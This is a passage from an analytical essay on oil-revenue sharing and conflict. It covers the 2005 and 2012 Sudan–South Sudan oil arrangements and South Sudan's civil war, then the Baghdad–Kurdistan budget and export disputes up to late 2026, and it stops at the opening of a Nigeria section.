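Even for wells that were plainly in the south, the southern government could not check the figures. Khartoum measured the oil, sold it and reported the price. Global Witness's investigators kept hearing the same question in Juba, the southern capital, "We get 50%, but 50% of what?" For 2005, the south believed that Sudan was producing 450,000 barrels a day, while the north put the figure at 330,000. The joint petroleum commission, which might have settled such disputes, had held no full meetings by 2007.

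### What Khartoum paid

The first transfer, of $800 million, reportedly came in February 2006, more than a year after the signing. The government in Khartoum did not say which period it covered. Some delay was probably unavoidable because the government had already sold part of its output in advance at below-market prices. Southern officials had expected to earn world prices immediately.

The yearly totals below come from Peace Accords Matrix, except the 2007 figure, which is Wennmann's. They don't all measure quite the same thing. The 544 million for 2005 is also hard to reconcile with a first payment of 800 million.

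| Year | Southern government's oil revenue (millions of dollars) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 544 | Southern officials called it insufficient |
| 2006 | 865 by September | The source does not give a starting date |
| 2007 | 1,458 | |
| 2008 | 2,888 | Oil prices reached a record in July |
| 2009 | 1,068 | Prices had collapsed |
| 2010 | 1,553 | The south's share was 1,802 |

These were large sums for a government that got 98 percent of its income from oil. In 2008 they came to about $341 per person in the south, more than twice what Kenya's government collected per person. Khartoum was clearly handing over at least some of the money it owed. A joint committee reported in August 2008 that Khartoum had been steadily paying its arrears for 2005 to 2007, with payments of $55.9 million.

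But it fell behind again. By March 2009 it owed the south $180 million, not counting oil from Abyei, and the 2010 figures show a shortfall of $249 million, or 14 percent of what was due. In 2009 the south's reported share of the revenue from southern oil was 42 percent, well below 49 percent. Fees, the savings account or underpayment could each explain the gap, and the totals alone don't show which.

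Arrears were visible, but other money might never have entered the accounts. To look for it, Global Witness compared Khartoum's production figures with those in the annual reports of the China National Petroleum Corporation, which operated the main blocks. Khartoum's figures were 9 percent lower for one group of blocks in 2007 and 14 percent lower for another. For 2005 they were 26 percent lower. The two sets of figures nearly matched for the only producing block that lay entirely in the north, where Khartoum did not have to share revenue with the south.

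Some reported prices were also strange. In February 2007 Khartoum recorded four sales of a southern crude at 15 to 23 cents a barrel. The same oil had sold for more than a hundred times as much a month earlier.

The company and the government later offered explanations, which Global Witness (2010) reported without accepting. The company said that processing and transport consumed up to 9 percent of the oil. The government said that water mixed into the crude had inflated the company's volumes. Processing and transport losses could explain the smallest gap, and might also explain why the figures matched in the north, since that block's pipeline ran only as far as Khartoum. But these losses alone cannot explain gaps of 14 or 26 percent. Global Witness (2010) also found a gap of 12 percent, or 12 million barrels, in the figures for 2009.

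None of this proves theft, but the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that a 10 percent undercount would mean Khartoum owed the south about 600 million dollars, more than three times the arrears as of March 2009. Both governments promised an independent audit, which could have settled the matter, but they had not completed it by September 2010, four months before the south was due to vote on independence.

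In October 2007 the SPLM walked out of the national unity government in protest. Global Witness' *Crude Calculations* calls mistrust over the oil revenue one of the primary reasons, and some southern legislators thought it was the main one. The party also complained about Abyei, the unmarked border and the northern troops still in the southern oil areas. It returned in December.

### Did the split keep the peace until 2011?

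Under the split, Khartoum received half the income from oil that it could not fully exploit during the war, and the south went from almost no revenue to a budget of over a billion dollars. The six years of peace under the split are weak evidence by themselves that sharing worked, because the 1972 agreement had kept the peace for eleven years with no oil revenue to share.

The promised referendum probably did more to keep the peace. A southern leader who suspected cheating in 2007 could put up with it for another three years and then leave with the oil, whereas going back to war would have put the vote at risk. This fits the SPLM's behavior, since it left the cabinet for two months but did not attack the oilfields. The referendum may also have encouraged Khartoum to take what it could before the vote. Many people believed that it was pumping the Abyei fields as fast as possible, though nobody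 outside the government could check.

The south's army was a second safeguard. Unlike the rebels in the bargaining model, the southerners did not disarm, so they could have closed the oilfields by force if Khartoum had stopped paying. Oil money helped pay for this deterrent. Global Witness reported in 2009 that both sides were rearming and spending perhaps half their income on their militaries. That may have kept both cautious, but it left less for schools and roads and would have made a new war much worse.

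United Nations peacekeeping looks like the weakest of the rival explanations. In 2005 the Security Council authorised up to 10,000 troops to monitor the ceasefire across a vast area. The troops may have kept small clashes from growing, but they did not prevent heavy fighting in Abyei in May 2008 or stop Sudan's army from seizing the district in May 2011.

These causes cannot be cleanly separated, because several changed at once. When the south became independent in July 2011, the revenue formula lapsed and there was no longer a referendum to wait for. Either change could therefore have led to the fighting of 2012. Most likely, the referendum and the separate army made the south willing to wait, and the oil money made waiting bearable. Without that money, the SPLM would have struggled even to pay its soldiers.

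The peace also covered only one of Sudan's wars. Rebels in Darfur, in the west, took up arms in 2003 while the government was negotiating with the south, and the war there killed hundreds of thousands of people. The government threatened to leave the talks if anyone put Darfur on the agenda. Wennmann describes this as a tactical choice, since peace with its strongest enemy let the government deal with the others one at a time. The 2005 agreement succeeded in that its two signatories did not go back to war, but the result looks much worse if deaths in the whole of Sudan are counted.

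Ordinary southerners benefited less than one would expect from the sums involved. In 2009 Southern Sudan had less than 50 kilometres of paved road, though it was larger than France and Belgium combined. In *Wealth sharing and peace processes*, Wennmann (2010) attributes the limited benefit partly to a government that could not yet plan or spend such amounts, and mentions allegations of corruption within the SPLM. Less depended on the revenue terms in Aceh than in Sudan, because Aceh's gas was already running out when the parties made peace.

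### Three quarters of the oil, and no way to export it

At independence South Sudan took about three quarters of the old country's oil production, and Sudan kept the pipelines, the processing plants and the port. The 2005 agreement did not cover oil after the interim period, and when that period ended the two governments had not agreed on a fee for using Sudan's facilities.

Each country could now cut off the other's oil income. South Sudan could not sell its oil without Sudan's pipelines, and a new route through East Africa would have taken years to build. Sudan had lost most of its oil income and badly needed the fees. If a barrel sold for 100 dollars and the fee was 25, a shutdown by either side would cost Sudan 25 dollars a barrel and South Sudan 75. The shared loss should have made both careful. But South Sudan would lose three times as much, and in 2011 it had hardly any other revenue,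 so Sudan could reasonably expect it to give in first.

Sudan asked for about 36 dollars a barrel and South Sudan offered about 1, but the two figures partly covered different things. The *Agreement between Sudan and South Sudan on Oil and related matters* (2012), published in the PA-X archive of peace agreements, eventually settled the dispute. It records that Sudan had first asked for 6 dollars as a pure transit fee, while South Sudan had suggested 63 or 69 cents. Most of the 36 dollars must therefore have been for something else, probably the use of the pipelines and plants and compensation for the oil that Sudan had lost.

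In late 2011 Sudan began to take southern oil in place of the fees it said South Sudan owed. South Sudan called this theft and valued the oil at $815 million. In January 2012 South Sudan ordered its wells to shut down, which took about 350,000 barrels a day off the market and eliminated almost all of its government's income.

The shutdown is hard to defend as a commercial decision. At 100 dollars a barrel, meeting Sudan's full demand of 36 dollars would still have left South Sudan with 64, but during the shutdown it earned nothing. The deal it finally got left it about 75 dollars, so it gained 11 dollars a barrel by holding out. At that rate, it takes almost six later barrels to make up for each barrel unsold, so recovering the loss from a shutdown of roughly 15 months would take about seven years of exports. This estimate exaggerates the cost, because the unsold oil was still in the ground.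 It also assumes that South Sudan could have trusted Sudan to stop seizing cargoes once it was getting 36 dollars a barrel.

The southern leadership seems to have seen the dispute as a matter of sovereignty, and some of its members apparently thought Sudan's government would collapse before theirs did. If so, part of the trouble was that the two governments disagreed about which would outlast the other. Their dependence on each other had given both a reason to settle, but it had also given each a way to hurt the other.

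The dispute soon became violent. In April 2012 South Sudan's army seized Heglig, which supplied about half of Sudan's remaining output, and held it for ten days. Sudan bombed targets across the border. The Security Council threatened both countries with sanctions unless they stopped fighting and returned to talks. The worst fighting came during the shutdown, probably because neither government was then earning any income from southern oil that fighting could put at risk.

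The two countries signed the oil agreement in September 2012, under African Union mediation. It sets these charges for each barrel of the South Sudanese government's own oil, depending on which of the two pipelines carries it:

| Charge per barrel (dollars) | Greater Nile pipeline | Petrodar pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Transport | 8.40 | 6.50 |
| Transit fee | 1.00 | 1.00 |
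| Compensation to Sudan | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| **Total** | **26.00** | **24.10** |

The compensation was to end once South Sudan had paid 3.028 billion dollars. At 15 dollars a barrel, that would take about 202 million barrels, or about 158,000 a day over the agreement's three-and-a-half-year term. South Sudan had to pay any remaining balance shortly before the term ended.

The 2012 agreement addresses several weaknesses of the 2005 deal. Each state owns the oil under its territory, so secession settled the question of ownership that the negotiators had left open in 2004. South Sudan may post two representatives at each processing plant, pumping station and relevant metering station in Sudan, and two at the port terminals, with full access to the documents. An independent party tests the meters. South Sudan recovered the proceeds of two disputed cargoes but gave up its other claims over seized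 oil.

The agreement also gives each side remedies if the other breaches it. If South Sudan does not pay, Sudan can sell enough southern oil to cover the bill. It can also suspend transport, shut the whole system 60 days later, and end the agreement if the shutdown lasts another 60 days. If Sudan blocks the oil in breach of the agreement, South Sudan can suspend its compensation payments and eventually end the agreement. Sudan's remedies are stronger because it physically controls the oil, and South Sudan's main protection is that Sudan wants the money.

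The oil stayed shut off after the signing because Sudan wanted security arrangements along the border first. In March 2013, the two governments finally agreed on a timetable to get oil flowing within two weeks (SAnews, *Sudan, South Sudan to restart oil flow*, 2013). South Sudan resumed production in April.

Fixed charges put all the risk of a falling oil price on the south. At 100 dollars a barrel, South Sudan kept about three quarters of the value of its oil, at 50 dollars about half, and at 30 dollars less than a fifth. Under the 2005 formula, both governments would have lost income when the price fell. Prices dropped to around 30 dollars in early 2016, and Sudan, which had little to gain from charges that made the wells not worth running, agreed to lower them.

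The two states' dependence on the pipeline has restrained war between them fairly well. They have accused each other of backing rebels, and Sudan threatened to close the pipelines again in 2013, but they have not fought another war over oil since the restart. Sudan even helped broker South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement, and a declaration the parties signed in Khartoum that June included plans for Sudan to help repair damaged southern oilfields.

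### Buying loyalty with oil

South Sudan's own civil war began in December 2013, eight months after oil production resumed. The best-known economic explanation comes from Alex de Waal, a scholar of the region who had advised the African Union's mediators. *When Kleptocracy Becomes Insolvent* (2014) argues that South Sudan's rulers held the country together by paying armed men for their loyalty, and that this system failed when the money ran short.

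At the time of the 2005 peace, the SPLM's army was only one of several armed forces in the south, and Khartoum had armed some of its southern rivals. In January 2006 Salva Kiir, the southern president, made a deal with the largest of these rivals that brought its fighters into the army and gave their commanders ranks and salaries. Oil revenue paid for the deal, which probably prevented a war among southerners.

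It also gave commanders a reason to mutiny. An officer who felt passed over could rebel, attack towns, and then negotiate a return to the army at a higher rank with more men on the payroll. De Waal compares this to a market in which the price of loyalty keeps rising as more sellers learn what it is worth. By independence the army had roughly 200,000 men. At 150 dollars a month, about what a private earned in the first years of peace, their basic pay alone would come to 360 million dollars a year, before officers' salaries, equipment or theft. According to de Waal, such spending used up most of the country's revenue and left almost nothing for public services.

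The 2012 shutdown then took away nearly all the income at once. The government borrowed and cut other spending, but Kiir had less to offer and, in de Waal's view, lacked the political skill to manage with less. When fighting broke out among soldiers in Juba on 15 December 2013, the army split quickly, and many units followed their commanders into rebellion under Riek Machar, the former vice president.

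The timing does not fit de Waal's theory perfectly. Money was tightest in 2012, but civil war did not begin until December 2013, when oil had been flowing for months. His defenders can answer that much of the new income went to repaying debts, and that commanders were reacting to what they expected to receive. Both answers are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, since a war in almost any year could then count in its favour.

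South Sudan also had a political crisis that had little to do with pay. Machar and other senior figures wanted to replace Kiir as the party's candidate in the elections due in 2015, and in July 2013 Kiir dismissed Machar and the entire cabinet. Once the shooting started, soldiers loyal to Kiir killed large numbers of Nuer civilians in Juba. Machar is Nuer, and many Nuer soldiers who deserted in the following days were probably reacting to the killing of their relatives, so they might have left even if the government had had plenty of money to pay them.

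Douglas Johnson's *The Crisis in South Sudan* (2014) traces the crisis further back, to a 1991 split in the SPLM that set southerners against each other for a decade and was never properly repaired. On this view, the enlarged army was always a collection of former enemies. De Waal would not deny that, but he and Johnson disagree about whether money was holding the army together or only postponing a fight over who would lead it.

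De Waal's account seems stronger on why the army broke up so fast than on why the crisis came in that month and along those lines. The 2005 deal gave a new government half of the oil revenue and put few effective limits on what its leaders did with the money. On his account, that freedom helped them buy off rivals and hold the south together until the referendum, but it also left them with an army they could afford only while the oil kept flowing.

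### The oil and the 2018 agreement in late 2026

Kiir and Machar signed a peace deal in 2015 that lasted barely a year, and another in 2018 that gave Machar's side a share of government posts. The unity government they formed in 2020 brought some calm, but Kiir kept control of most of the state's money and armed forces.

That agreement has largely broken down. Fighting between government and opposition forces escalated in early 2025, and Kiir's government put Machar under house arrest that March. Machar is on trial for treason and murder and denies the charges. allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026), an analysis by Guyo Chepe Turi and Said Abdullahi of the Institute for Security Studies, describes how Kiir replaced opposition ministers and legislators with allies. In July 2026 Kiir also amended the deal to drop its conditions for elections, which included a census and a new constitution. Machar's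 forces have allied with another rebel group and attacked government troops.

On 22 September 2026 Kiir dissolved the unity government and dismissed all the vice presidents. Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) reports that Kiir remains president during the election period and appointed the caretaker ministers, including those for finance and petroleum. The electoral commission has since moved the country's first national elections from December to 11 February 2027, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026).

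This looks like a plain case of the commitment problem. The 2018 deal gave Machar's side posts that Kiir could take back, and he did once Machar's side was weak enough. Turi and Abdullahi add that wars in Sudan and eastern Congo drew away the foreign attention that had kept some pressure on the parties.

Sudan's army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The 2005 and 2012 agreements both assumed that one government controlled the north. South Sudan's oil now crosses a war zone, where the army holds the port and the RSF has held ground along the route. In February 2024 the larger pipeline ruptured, and repair crews could not safely reach it because of fighting in the area. South Sudan lost most of its exports for about a year.

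In December 2025 the RSF captured Heglig, where Sudan's processing plant also handles some southern crude. South Sudanese troops then moved in to guard the site under an arrangement with both Sudanese sides, so Kiir now has to keep both content. Africa Intelligence's *Hemeti holds hushed talks with southern neighbour* (2026) reported in May that the RSF leader was visiting Juba regularly to discuss security and the division of oil revenue. In September its *RSF presses Juba to control oil revenues* (2026) reported that both sides were pressing Kiir, with Heglig again central to the talks. In Radio Tamazuj's *South Sudan oil is being used as a political weapon, expert says* (2026), Taj Elkhazin of Carleton University argues that each side uses access to the oil as leverage.

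South Sudan has already spent some of its future oil income, often by borrowing from oil traders against cargoes it has yet to deliver. In mid-2026 the High Court in London upheld an order barring South Sudan from new deals of this kind during a dispute with one trader, BB Energy. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that a partial settlement then gave the government limited access to such loans again, and that BB Energy received three more cargoes. If de Waal is right about what keeps commanders loyal, this is dangerous for a government that is fighting rebels and preparing for an election.

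The army-led government in Khartoum still wants its transit fees for South Sudan's oil. In November 2026 it signed a memorandum with South Sudan on keeping the oil moving and protecting the pipelines (Lasuba, 2026, *South Sudan, Sudan sign MoU on crude oil volumes*). The two governments, which have argued since 2005 about how much oil there is, also promised to improve the accounting for the fees, audit crude volumes and reconcile their figures by June 2027.

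## Iraq: the Kurdish region's share of the budget and its own oil exports

Sudan's 2005 agreement fixed the split of southern oil revenue for six years. Iraq's constitution of the same year promised each region a fair share but set no percentage, so the Kurdish region in the north has had to bargain over its share in almost every budget. Baghdad has cut off payments to pressure the region, and the region has sold oil without Baghdad's permission. Even so, their forces have fought each other on a significant scale only once since 2005, in October 2017.

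The Kurds had their safety and self-rule to protect when the constitutional talks began. They had rebelled several times against governments in Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein's army killed at least 50,000 Kurdish civilians in 1988. After the Gulf War of 1991 they governed themselves under the protection of Western aircraft. By 2003, when a US-led invasion overthrew Saddam, they had a parliament in Erbil and their own army, the Peshmerga.

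### What the constitution left open

Four articles of the constitution matter most for oil:

- **Article 111** makes oil and gas the property of all the people of Iraq, in all its regions and provinces.
- **Article 112** has the federal government manage oil from "present fields" together with the producing regions and provinces. It must distribute the revenue fairly, in proportion to population, with extra money for a time for areas that the old regime had deprived. A later law was to settle the details.
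- **Article 115** leaves to the regions every power that is not exclusively federal, and gives regional law priority where the two levels share a power.
- **Article 121** allows a region to change how national law applies on its territory, except in exclusively federal matters. It also entitles regions to an equitable share of national revenue and to their own security forces.

"Present fields" could mean fields producing in 2005 or all fields known by then. Taq Taq, in the Kurdish region, had been known since the 1970s but had produced almost nothing. The article also does not specify who manages fields discovered later.

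Kurdish leaders argued that the region had the right to manage new fields, because the constitution's list of exclusively federal powers does not mention oil. They read Article 111 as settling who owned the oil, but not who could sign contracts for it. Federal officials replied that only a national government can act for all the people who own the oil. They also argued that exporting oil is foreign trade, which is on the exclusively federal list. Both readings are defensible, though the Kurdish one seems stronger on drilling than on exports.

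In February 2007 Iraq's cabinet approved a draft national oil law meant to settle the dispute between Baghdad and the Kurdish region. Parliament never passed it, partly because the two sides could not agree which fields a national company would control. That August the region passed its own oil law, and it went on to sign dozens of production-sharing contracts, under which a company recovers its costs and then keeps part of the oil as profit. Baghdad called the contracts illegal and shut some of the companies out of its much larger southern fields.

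The vague wording probably helped get the constitution approved, much as leaving ownership unresolved had helped in Sudan, but it meant parliament had to decide how to divide the money.

### Why 17 percent came to about 12

Parliament instead set the Kurdish region's share in each year's budget. From the mid-2000s, that share was nominally 17 percent, roughly the region's assumed share of the population. Nobody could check the assumption, because Iraq held no complete census between 1987 and 2024. The 17 percent rested only on each year's budget law, whereas Nigeria's constitution guarantees its oil states a minimum share of the revenue from their own oil.

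The region's 17 percent share applied only to what was left of the budget after Baghdad deducted "sovereign" expenses, such as the army, the foreign ministry, debt payments, war reparations to Kuwait and the costs of the oil industry. If the budget were 100 trillion dinars and these expenses took 30 trillion, the region would get 17 percent of the remaining 70 trillion, or 11.9 trillion. Kurdish officials usually put their real share at 10 to 12 percent.

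The sum could shrink further if Baghdad calculated the share from actual spending. If it delayed roads and power stations and spent only 55 trillion of the planned 70 trillion, the region's share would fall to 9.35 trillion.

Federal officials defended the deductions by saying that Kurds also benefit from embassies and national defence, and must help repay the country's debts. Kurdish officials objected that Baghdad decided which expenses counted as sovereign. Through the deductions, the Kurds helped pay for the federal army, while Baghdad usually refused to pay for the Peshmerga. A larger headline percentage would not have solved this, because whoever controls the deductions can increase them to offset it.

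### Oil through Turkey, a common enemy and the fight for Kirkuk

The arrangement broke down in early 2014. The region had finished a pipeline to the Turkish border and begun pumping oil to Ceyhan, a Turkish port on the Mediterranean. Baghdad stopped its monthly transfers, and in May the first tanker of this oil left Ceyhan.

Federal officials thought the region wanted its full share of southern oil revenue while keeping the income from its own oil. Kurdish officials said Baghdad had forced the region to sell oil for itself by cutting off its money. The order of events gives each side some support, because when the money stopped, the region was already pumping oil but had not yet sold a cargo from the pipeline.

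In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, and the federal army collapsed across the north. The Peshmerga moved into Kirkuk, an oil-rich city that both sides claimed, and took over two of its main producing areas in July. Baghdad and Erbil now had a common enemy and reason to revive the oil bargain. They revived it in December, but both broke it within months. The region delivered less oil than promised, and Baghdad paid less money. Oil prices had roughly halved, so there was much less revenue to share.

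By mid-2015 the region was selling oil for itself again, but even with Kirkuk's fields it could not pay its bills. It borrowed from oil traders against future cargoes and fell months behind on salaries. In 2016 it cut most public employees' pay by 15 to 75 percent.

The Kurdish region held a vote on independence on 25 September 2017, after Islamic State had lost Mosul, and about 93 percent voted yes. Baghdad regarded the vote as unconstitutional, especially because it included Kirkuk and other disputed areas. Kurdish leaders said Baghdad had already broken the constitution by withholding the region's share of the budget and by never holding a vote on Kirkuk's future, which the constitution had required by the end of 2007.

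On 16 October federal troops and allied militias advanced on Kirkuk. Many Peshmerga units loyal to one of the two main Kurdish parties, the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), withdrew with little resistance. Elsewhere the two sides shelled each other, and dozens of people died before a truce at the end of the month. The region lost the Kirkuk fields, which had supplied about half of its oil exports.

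### New terms in almost every budget

Baghdad's 2018 budget cut the region's share from 17 percent to 12.67 percent. Federal officials said the new figure matched the region's share of the population. Kurdish parties saw the cut as punishment for the independence vote, and the timing makes that plausible. The bargaining model also predicts such a cut, since Baghdad was the stronger side and its military position had improved a few months earlier.

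The terms on which the region was supposed to exchange oil for budget money kept changing:

| Deal | What the region was to deliver | What Baghdad was to pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 550,000 barrels a day, including 300,000 from Kirkuk | 17 percent share, plus up to $1 billion for the Peshmerga | Broke down in mid-2015 |
| 2019 budget | 250,000 barrels a day | 12.67 percent share, including salaries | Region delivered no oil; Baghdad paid most salaries until April 2020 |
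| 2021 budget | Income from 250,000 barrels a day | 12.67 percent share | Baghdad paid part, usually 200 billion dinars a month |
| 2023 budget | 400,000 barrels a day | 12.67 percent share | Pipeline already closed; Baghdad lent money for salaries |
| September 2025 | All output, at least 230,000 barrels a day, less up to 50,000 for local use | Salaries, plus an initial $16 a barrel for the oil companies | Exports resumed |

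In 2019 Baghdad kept paying the Kurdish region's salaries although the region had not handed over any oil, partly because the prime minister at the time was on good terms with the Kurdish parties. A change of government or a fall in the oil price could end this goodwill, and both happened in 2020.

### Two rulings and the 2025 export deal

In February 2022 Iraq's Federal Supreme Court struck down the Kurdish region's 2007 oil law and ordered the region to hand over all its oil. The federal government considered the constitutional argument settled. The Kurdish government rejected the ruling as political, pointing out that parliament had never passed the law on the court that the constitution requires, so the court still operated under a law older than the constitution. The region kept exporting for another year, which suggests that the ruling mattered less than control of the pipeline.

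An arbitration case against Turkey had more effect. In 2014 Iraq complained to the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris that Turkey was loading Kurdish oil without Baghdad's consent, in breach of a 1973 pipeline treaty. The Kurdish region was not a party to the case. In 2023 the arbitrators ordered Turkey to pay Iraq about $1.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Explainer-What are the disputes between Iraq's federal government and Kurdistan region?* (2026). That March, Turkey stopped the flow through the pipeline, which had been carrying about 450,000 barrels a day, most of it from the region.

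The closure lasted two and a half years. Producers in the region sold oil locally at a steep discount, and much of it left by truck for Iran and Turkey. Federal officials called this smuggling, while Kurdish officials said the companies had no other way to stay in business.

Public employees again bore much of the burden. The region needed more than 900 billion dinars a month for salaries, and in late 2023 Baghdad agreed to lend 700 billion. In 2024 the Federal Supreme Court ordered Baghdad to pay the region's employees directly and the region to hand over its oil and other revenue, but the two governments still argued over how to carry out the order. In May 2025 the federal finance ministry stopped paying the salaries, saying that the region had used up its 12.67 percent share of actual spending.

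That led to a deal in July 2025 and a three-way agreement with the oil companies in September. The region agreed to deliver its oil to the State Organization for Marketing of Oil (SOMO), the federal oil seller. Pumping restarted on 27 September at somewhat under 200,000 barrels a day. According to Van Heuvelen (2026), in *Baghdad starts top-up payments to KRG oil companies*, the $16 a barrel for the companies was only an initial payment, and an independent consultant's audit would determine the final amount. In October 2026 Baghdad was making further payments in line with the companies' contracts with the Kurdish region, which it had once sued to invalidate.

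The companies' payments were more secure than the salaries of the region's employees. The companies received their initial payment at Ceyhan in oil that a trader could sell for them, so they did not have to wait for a transfer from Baghdad. Teachers and police officers still depended on a monthly decision by the federal finance ministry, and their salaries continued to arrive late.

### Budget, pipeline and oilfields in late 2026

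By September 2026 Baghdad seemed to have won the argument over who controls the region's crude, but Turkey still decided the timetable, according to Amwaj Media's *Iraq "Controls its Northern Exports, but Ankara Sets Timetable"* (2026). Turkey had given notice that the 1973 treaty would end in July 2026, and the two countries replaced it with a temporary agreement. Mahmoud's *Iraq and Turkey near 12-month deal to keep pumping crude oil* (2026) had reported that the agreement would last a year, so Iraq will probably have to bargain again in 2027. The agreement also includes an expected volume of 750,000 barrels a day, which Van Heuvelen's *Turkey pipeline deal sets challenging target for Iraqi oil exports* (2026) describes as difficult to meet.

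War in the Gulf has made this route more valuable by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iraq's main outlet. In July, exports through Hormuz and Ceyhan together averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day, according to Arab News' *Iraq oil exports jump in July before latest escalation in war* (2026). That was about three times the estimate for June but far below the pre-war level.

In November Baghdad also reopened its own pipeline from Kirkuk towards Turkey, at an initial 120,000 barrels a day. Enerdata's *Iraq resumes Kirkuk-Ceyhan (Türkiye) oil flows* (2026) reports a plan to raise this to 500,000 but gives no date. Van Heuvelen's *Federal Iraqi pipeline ready to restart Turkey oil exports* (2026) forecast that it would add a second northern route without raising total exports. The pipeline could still change the bargaining, because Baghdad now depends less on the Kurdish pipeline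 to export Kirkuk's oil.

The 2027 budget has reopened the question of the region's share, and Baghdad is again offering 12.67 percent. According to Alsumaria's *إقليم كردستان يرفض حصة 12.67% من الموازنة ويطالب برفعها إلى 14%* (2026), the Kurdish government wants at least 14 percent, a figure it takes from the latest census, and wants salaries kept out of the dispute. More than a million people in the region draw a public salary or other regular state payment. A second Alsumaria report, *إقليم كردستان يرفض الإنفاق الفعلي في مسودة موازنة 2027*, identifies the phrase "actual spending" and the oil quota as the main points of dispute.

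The oil delivery quota matters far more to the Kurdish region's revenue than its percentage share of the budget. Mahmoud's *Iraq's biggest ever budget for 2027 built for boom times* (2026) reports that the draft budget plans spending of 217.2 trillion dinars. Raising the region's share from 12.67 to 14 percent would give it another 2.9 trillion dinars before deductions. But the draft makes the entire share, up to 27.5 trillion dinars, conditional on the region delivering 400,000 barrels a day through Ceyhan.

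The region says it cannot deliver its full quota. Rudaw's *Iraq plans joint management of Kurdistan oilfields amid budget dispute* puts the region's production at around 250,000 barrels a day. The region uses 50,000 of those itself, which leaves about half the quota. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Mohammed Tamim, says that federal intelligence indicates production of more than 400,000, and he wants to know where the rest goes. The Kurdish government cites an estimate of 255,000 by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, and says that 42 federal officials already supervise exports to Turkey. Even if the region produced exactly 400,000, it would fall short of the quota after its own use.

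Baghdad proposes to remedy this by stationing SOMO staff at the oilfields. That could help both sides if they accept the readings, and a Kurdish member of parliament told Rudaw that it would stop Baghdad from imposing false figures on the region. But the draft would also require the region to hand over any natural gas beyond its daily needs, and the two sides could dispute that amount too.

Both Baghdad and the Kurdish region are short of money. PeyamaKurd's *Fraksiyonên Kurdistanî* (2026) reports that the draft budget projects revenue of only 174 trillion dinars, so Baghdad would have to borrow or otherwise find about a fifth of its planned spending. The two main Kurdish parties, usually rivals, have jointly refused to vote for the draft, objecting that the region's share would be the lowest in five years. The headline percentage has not changed since 2018, so the reduction probably comes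 from how the draft calculates the amount.

On 24 November the prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, ordered federal officials to take over the Kurdish region's border crossings. He also told the oil ministry to manage oil fields that Kurdish forces control outside the region. Naharnet's *Iraq PM orders federal control of Kurdish border crossings, oil fields* (2026) reports that the government's stated aim was to stop oil smuggling, and Zaidi had also moved against an Iran-backed militia near Baghdad over smuggling. The region's prime minister, Masrour Barzani, rejected the order on the oil fields. Van Heuvelen's *Zaidi targets KRG oil fields in centralization push* (2026) reports no sign of imminent military action but compares the demands with those that preceded the fighting in 2017.

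A meeting hosted by Iraq's most senior judge eased the standoff on 1 December. The two sides said they had settled three of four disputes, and they promised to respect court rulings and avoid escalation. Lee (2026) adds in *Baghdad, Erbil Reach Partial Agreement on Kurdistan Disputes* that a committee including both main Kurdish parties is to monitor the deal. Neither government has revealed the deal's terms, according to Amwaj Media's *Iraq's 'National Dialogue' Claims Breakthrough Amid Heated Rhetoric* (2026).

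The calm may not last. Two days later Aldroubi (2026), in *Iraq power struggle escalates as Baghdad and Erbil exchange heated words*, reported protests across the region and a warning from Masoud Barzani, Masrour's father and the region's former president, that the region would not submit to unconstitutional decisions. محەممەد (2026), in *گوتەبێژی حکومەتی عێراق*, reported that a federal spokesman said on 4 December that the budget law would include the Federal Supreme Court's rulings on the region's revenue. Kurdish leaders have resisted those rulings for years.

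### Did the money keep the peace?

Baghdad stopped paying the Kurdish region's budget share in 2014. If the payments had been preventing war, fighting between the two sides should have become more likely, but they spent the next three years fighting Islamic State, often in coordination. The obvious explanation is their common enemy, and they fought each other in October 2017, three months after the recapture of Mosul. But the Kurdish region also voted on independence during those months, so the timing alone cannot show whether the fighting resulted from the vote or from the weakening of Islamic State.

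Like the southern Sudanese, the Kurds also kept their army, the Peshmerga, so the federal government would have had to fight to abolish the region's autonomy. The Kurds could not hold Kirkuk once part of that army withdrew, but they stopped federal columns closer to the region's own territory. When the fighting ended, the front line was close to the 2003 boundary. The Peshmerga seem to have deterred the federal government from taking the region itself, but not the land it had gained in 2014.

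Foreign governments helped both sides. The United States armed and trained Iraqi and Kurdish forces to fight Islamic State, and in 2017 pressed them to stop fighting each other. Turkey gave the region a way to sell oil without Baghdad, which made independence look more affordable, but then opposed the vote and backed Baghdad's response. Unlike South Sudan, which depended on its former enemy's pipeline, the Kurdish region depended on a neighbour that could help it against Baghdad but did not want it to become a state.

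Revenue sharing probably made staying in Iraq more attractive to the Kurdish region, because most of the country's oil is in the south. In 2016, federal Iraq exported about 3.3 million barrels a day and the region about 500,000, of which perhaps 200,000 came from Kirkuk's fields. If Baghdad had deducted 30 percent of the combined revenue for sovereign expenses and paid the region 17 percent of the rest, the region would have received the value of about 450,000 barrels a day. That is less than the 500,000 it exported on its own, but more than the 300,000 it would have exported without Kirkuk.

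This comparison overstates the value of independent exports, since oil companies, Turkey and lenders all took a share of the region's 500,000 barrels. Exporting independently was perhaps about as good as a fully paid 17 percent budget share when the region had Kirkuk's oil, but clearly worse without it. Even a 12.67 percent share, calculated on the same basis, was worth about 340,000 barrels. This helps explain why the region went back to bargaining over the budget after 2017 even though Baghdad had cut its offer.

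The arrangement was weak because Baghdad could stop the payments at any time. Kurdish leaders used the missing payments to argue that partnership with Baghdad had failed, so reliable transfers might have weakened the case for the 2017 independence referendum. They might not have prevented it, since many Kurds wanted a state for reasons unrelated to the budget. Masoud Barzani, whose term as the region's president had expired two years earlier, also had political reasons to hold the referendum.

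Withholding money may have replaced some violence. A government that can stop salaries can apply pressure more easily than by sending tanks, and it can reverse the decision within a week. The region could hold back oil instead of attacking a pipeline. But this pressure did not prevent the use of tanks in 2017, and it fell mainly on public employees, who had no control over how much oil the region delivered.

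## Nigeria: a fixed share for the oil states and payments to militants

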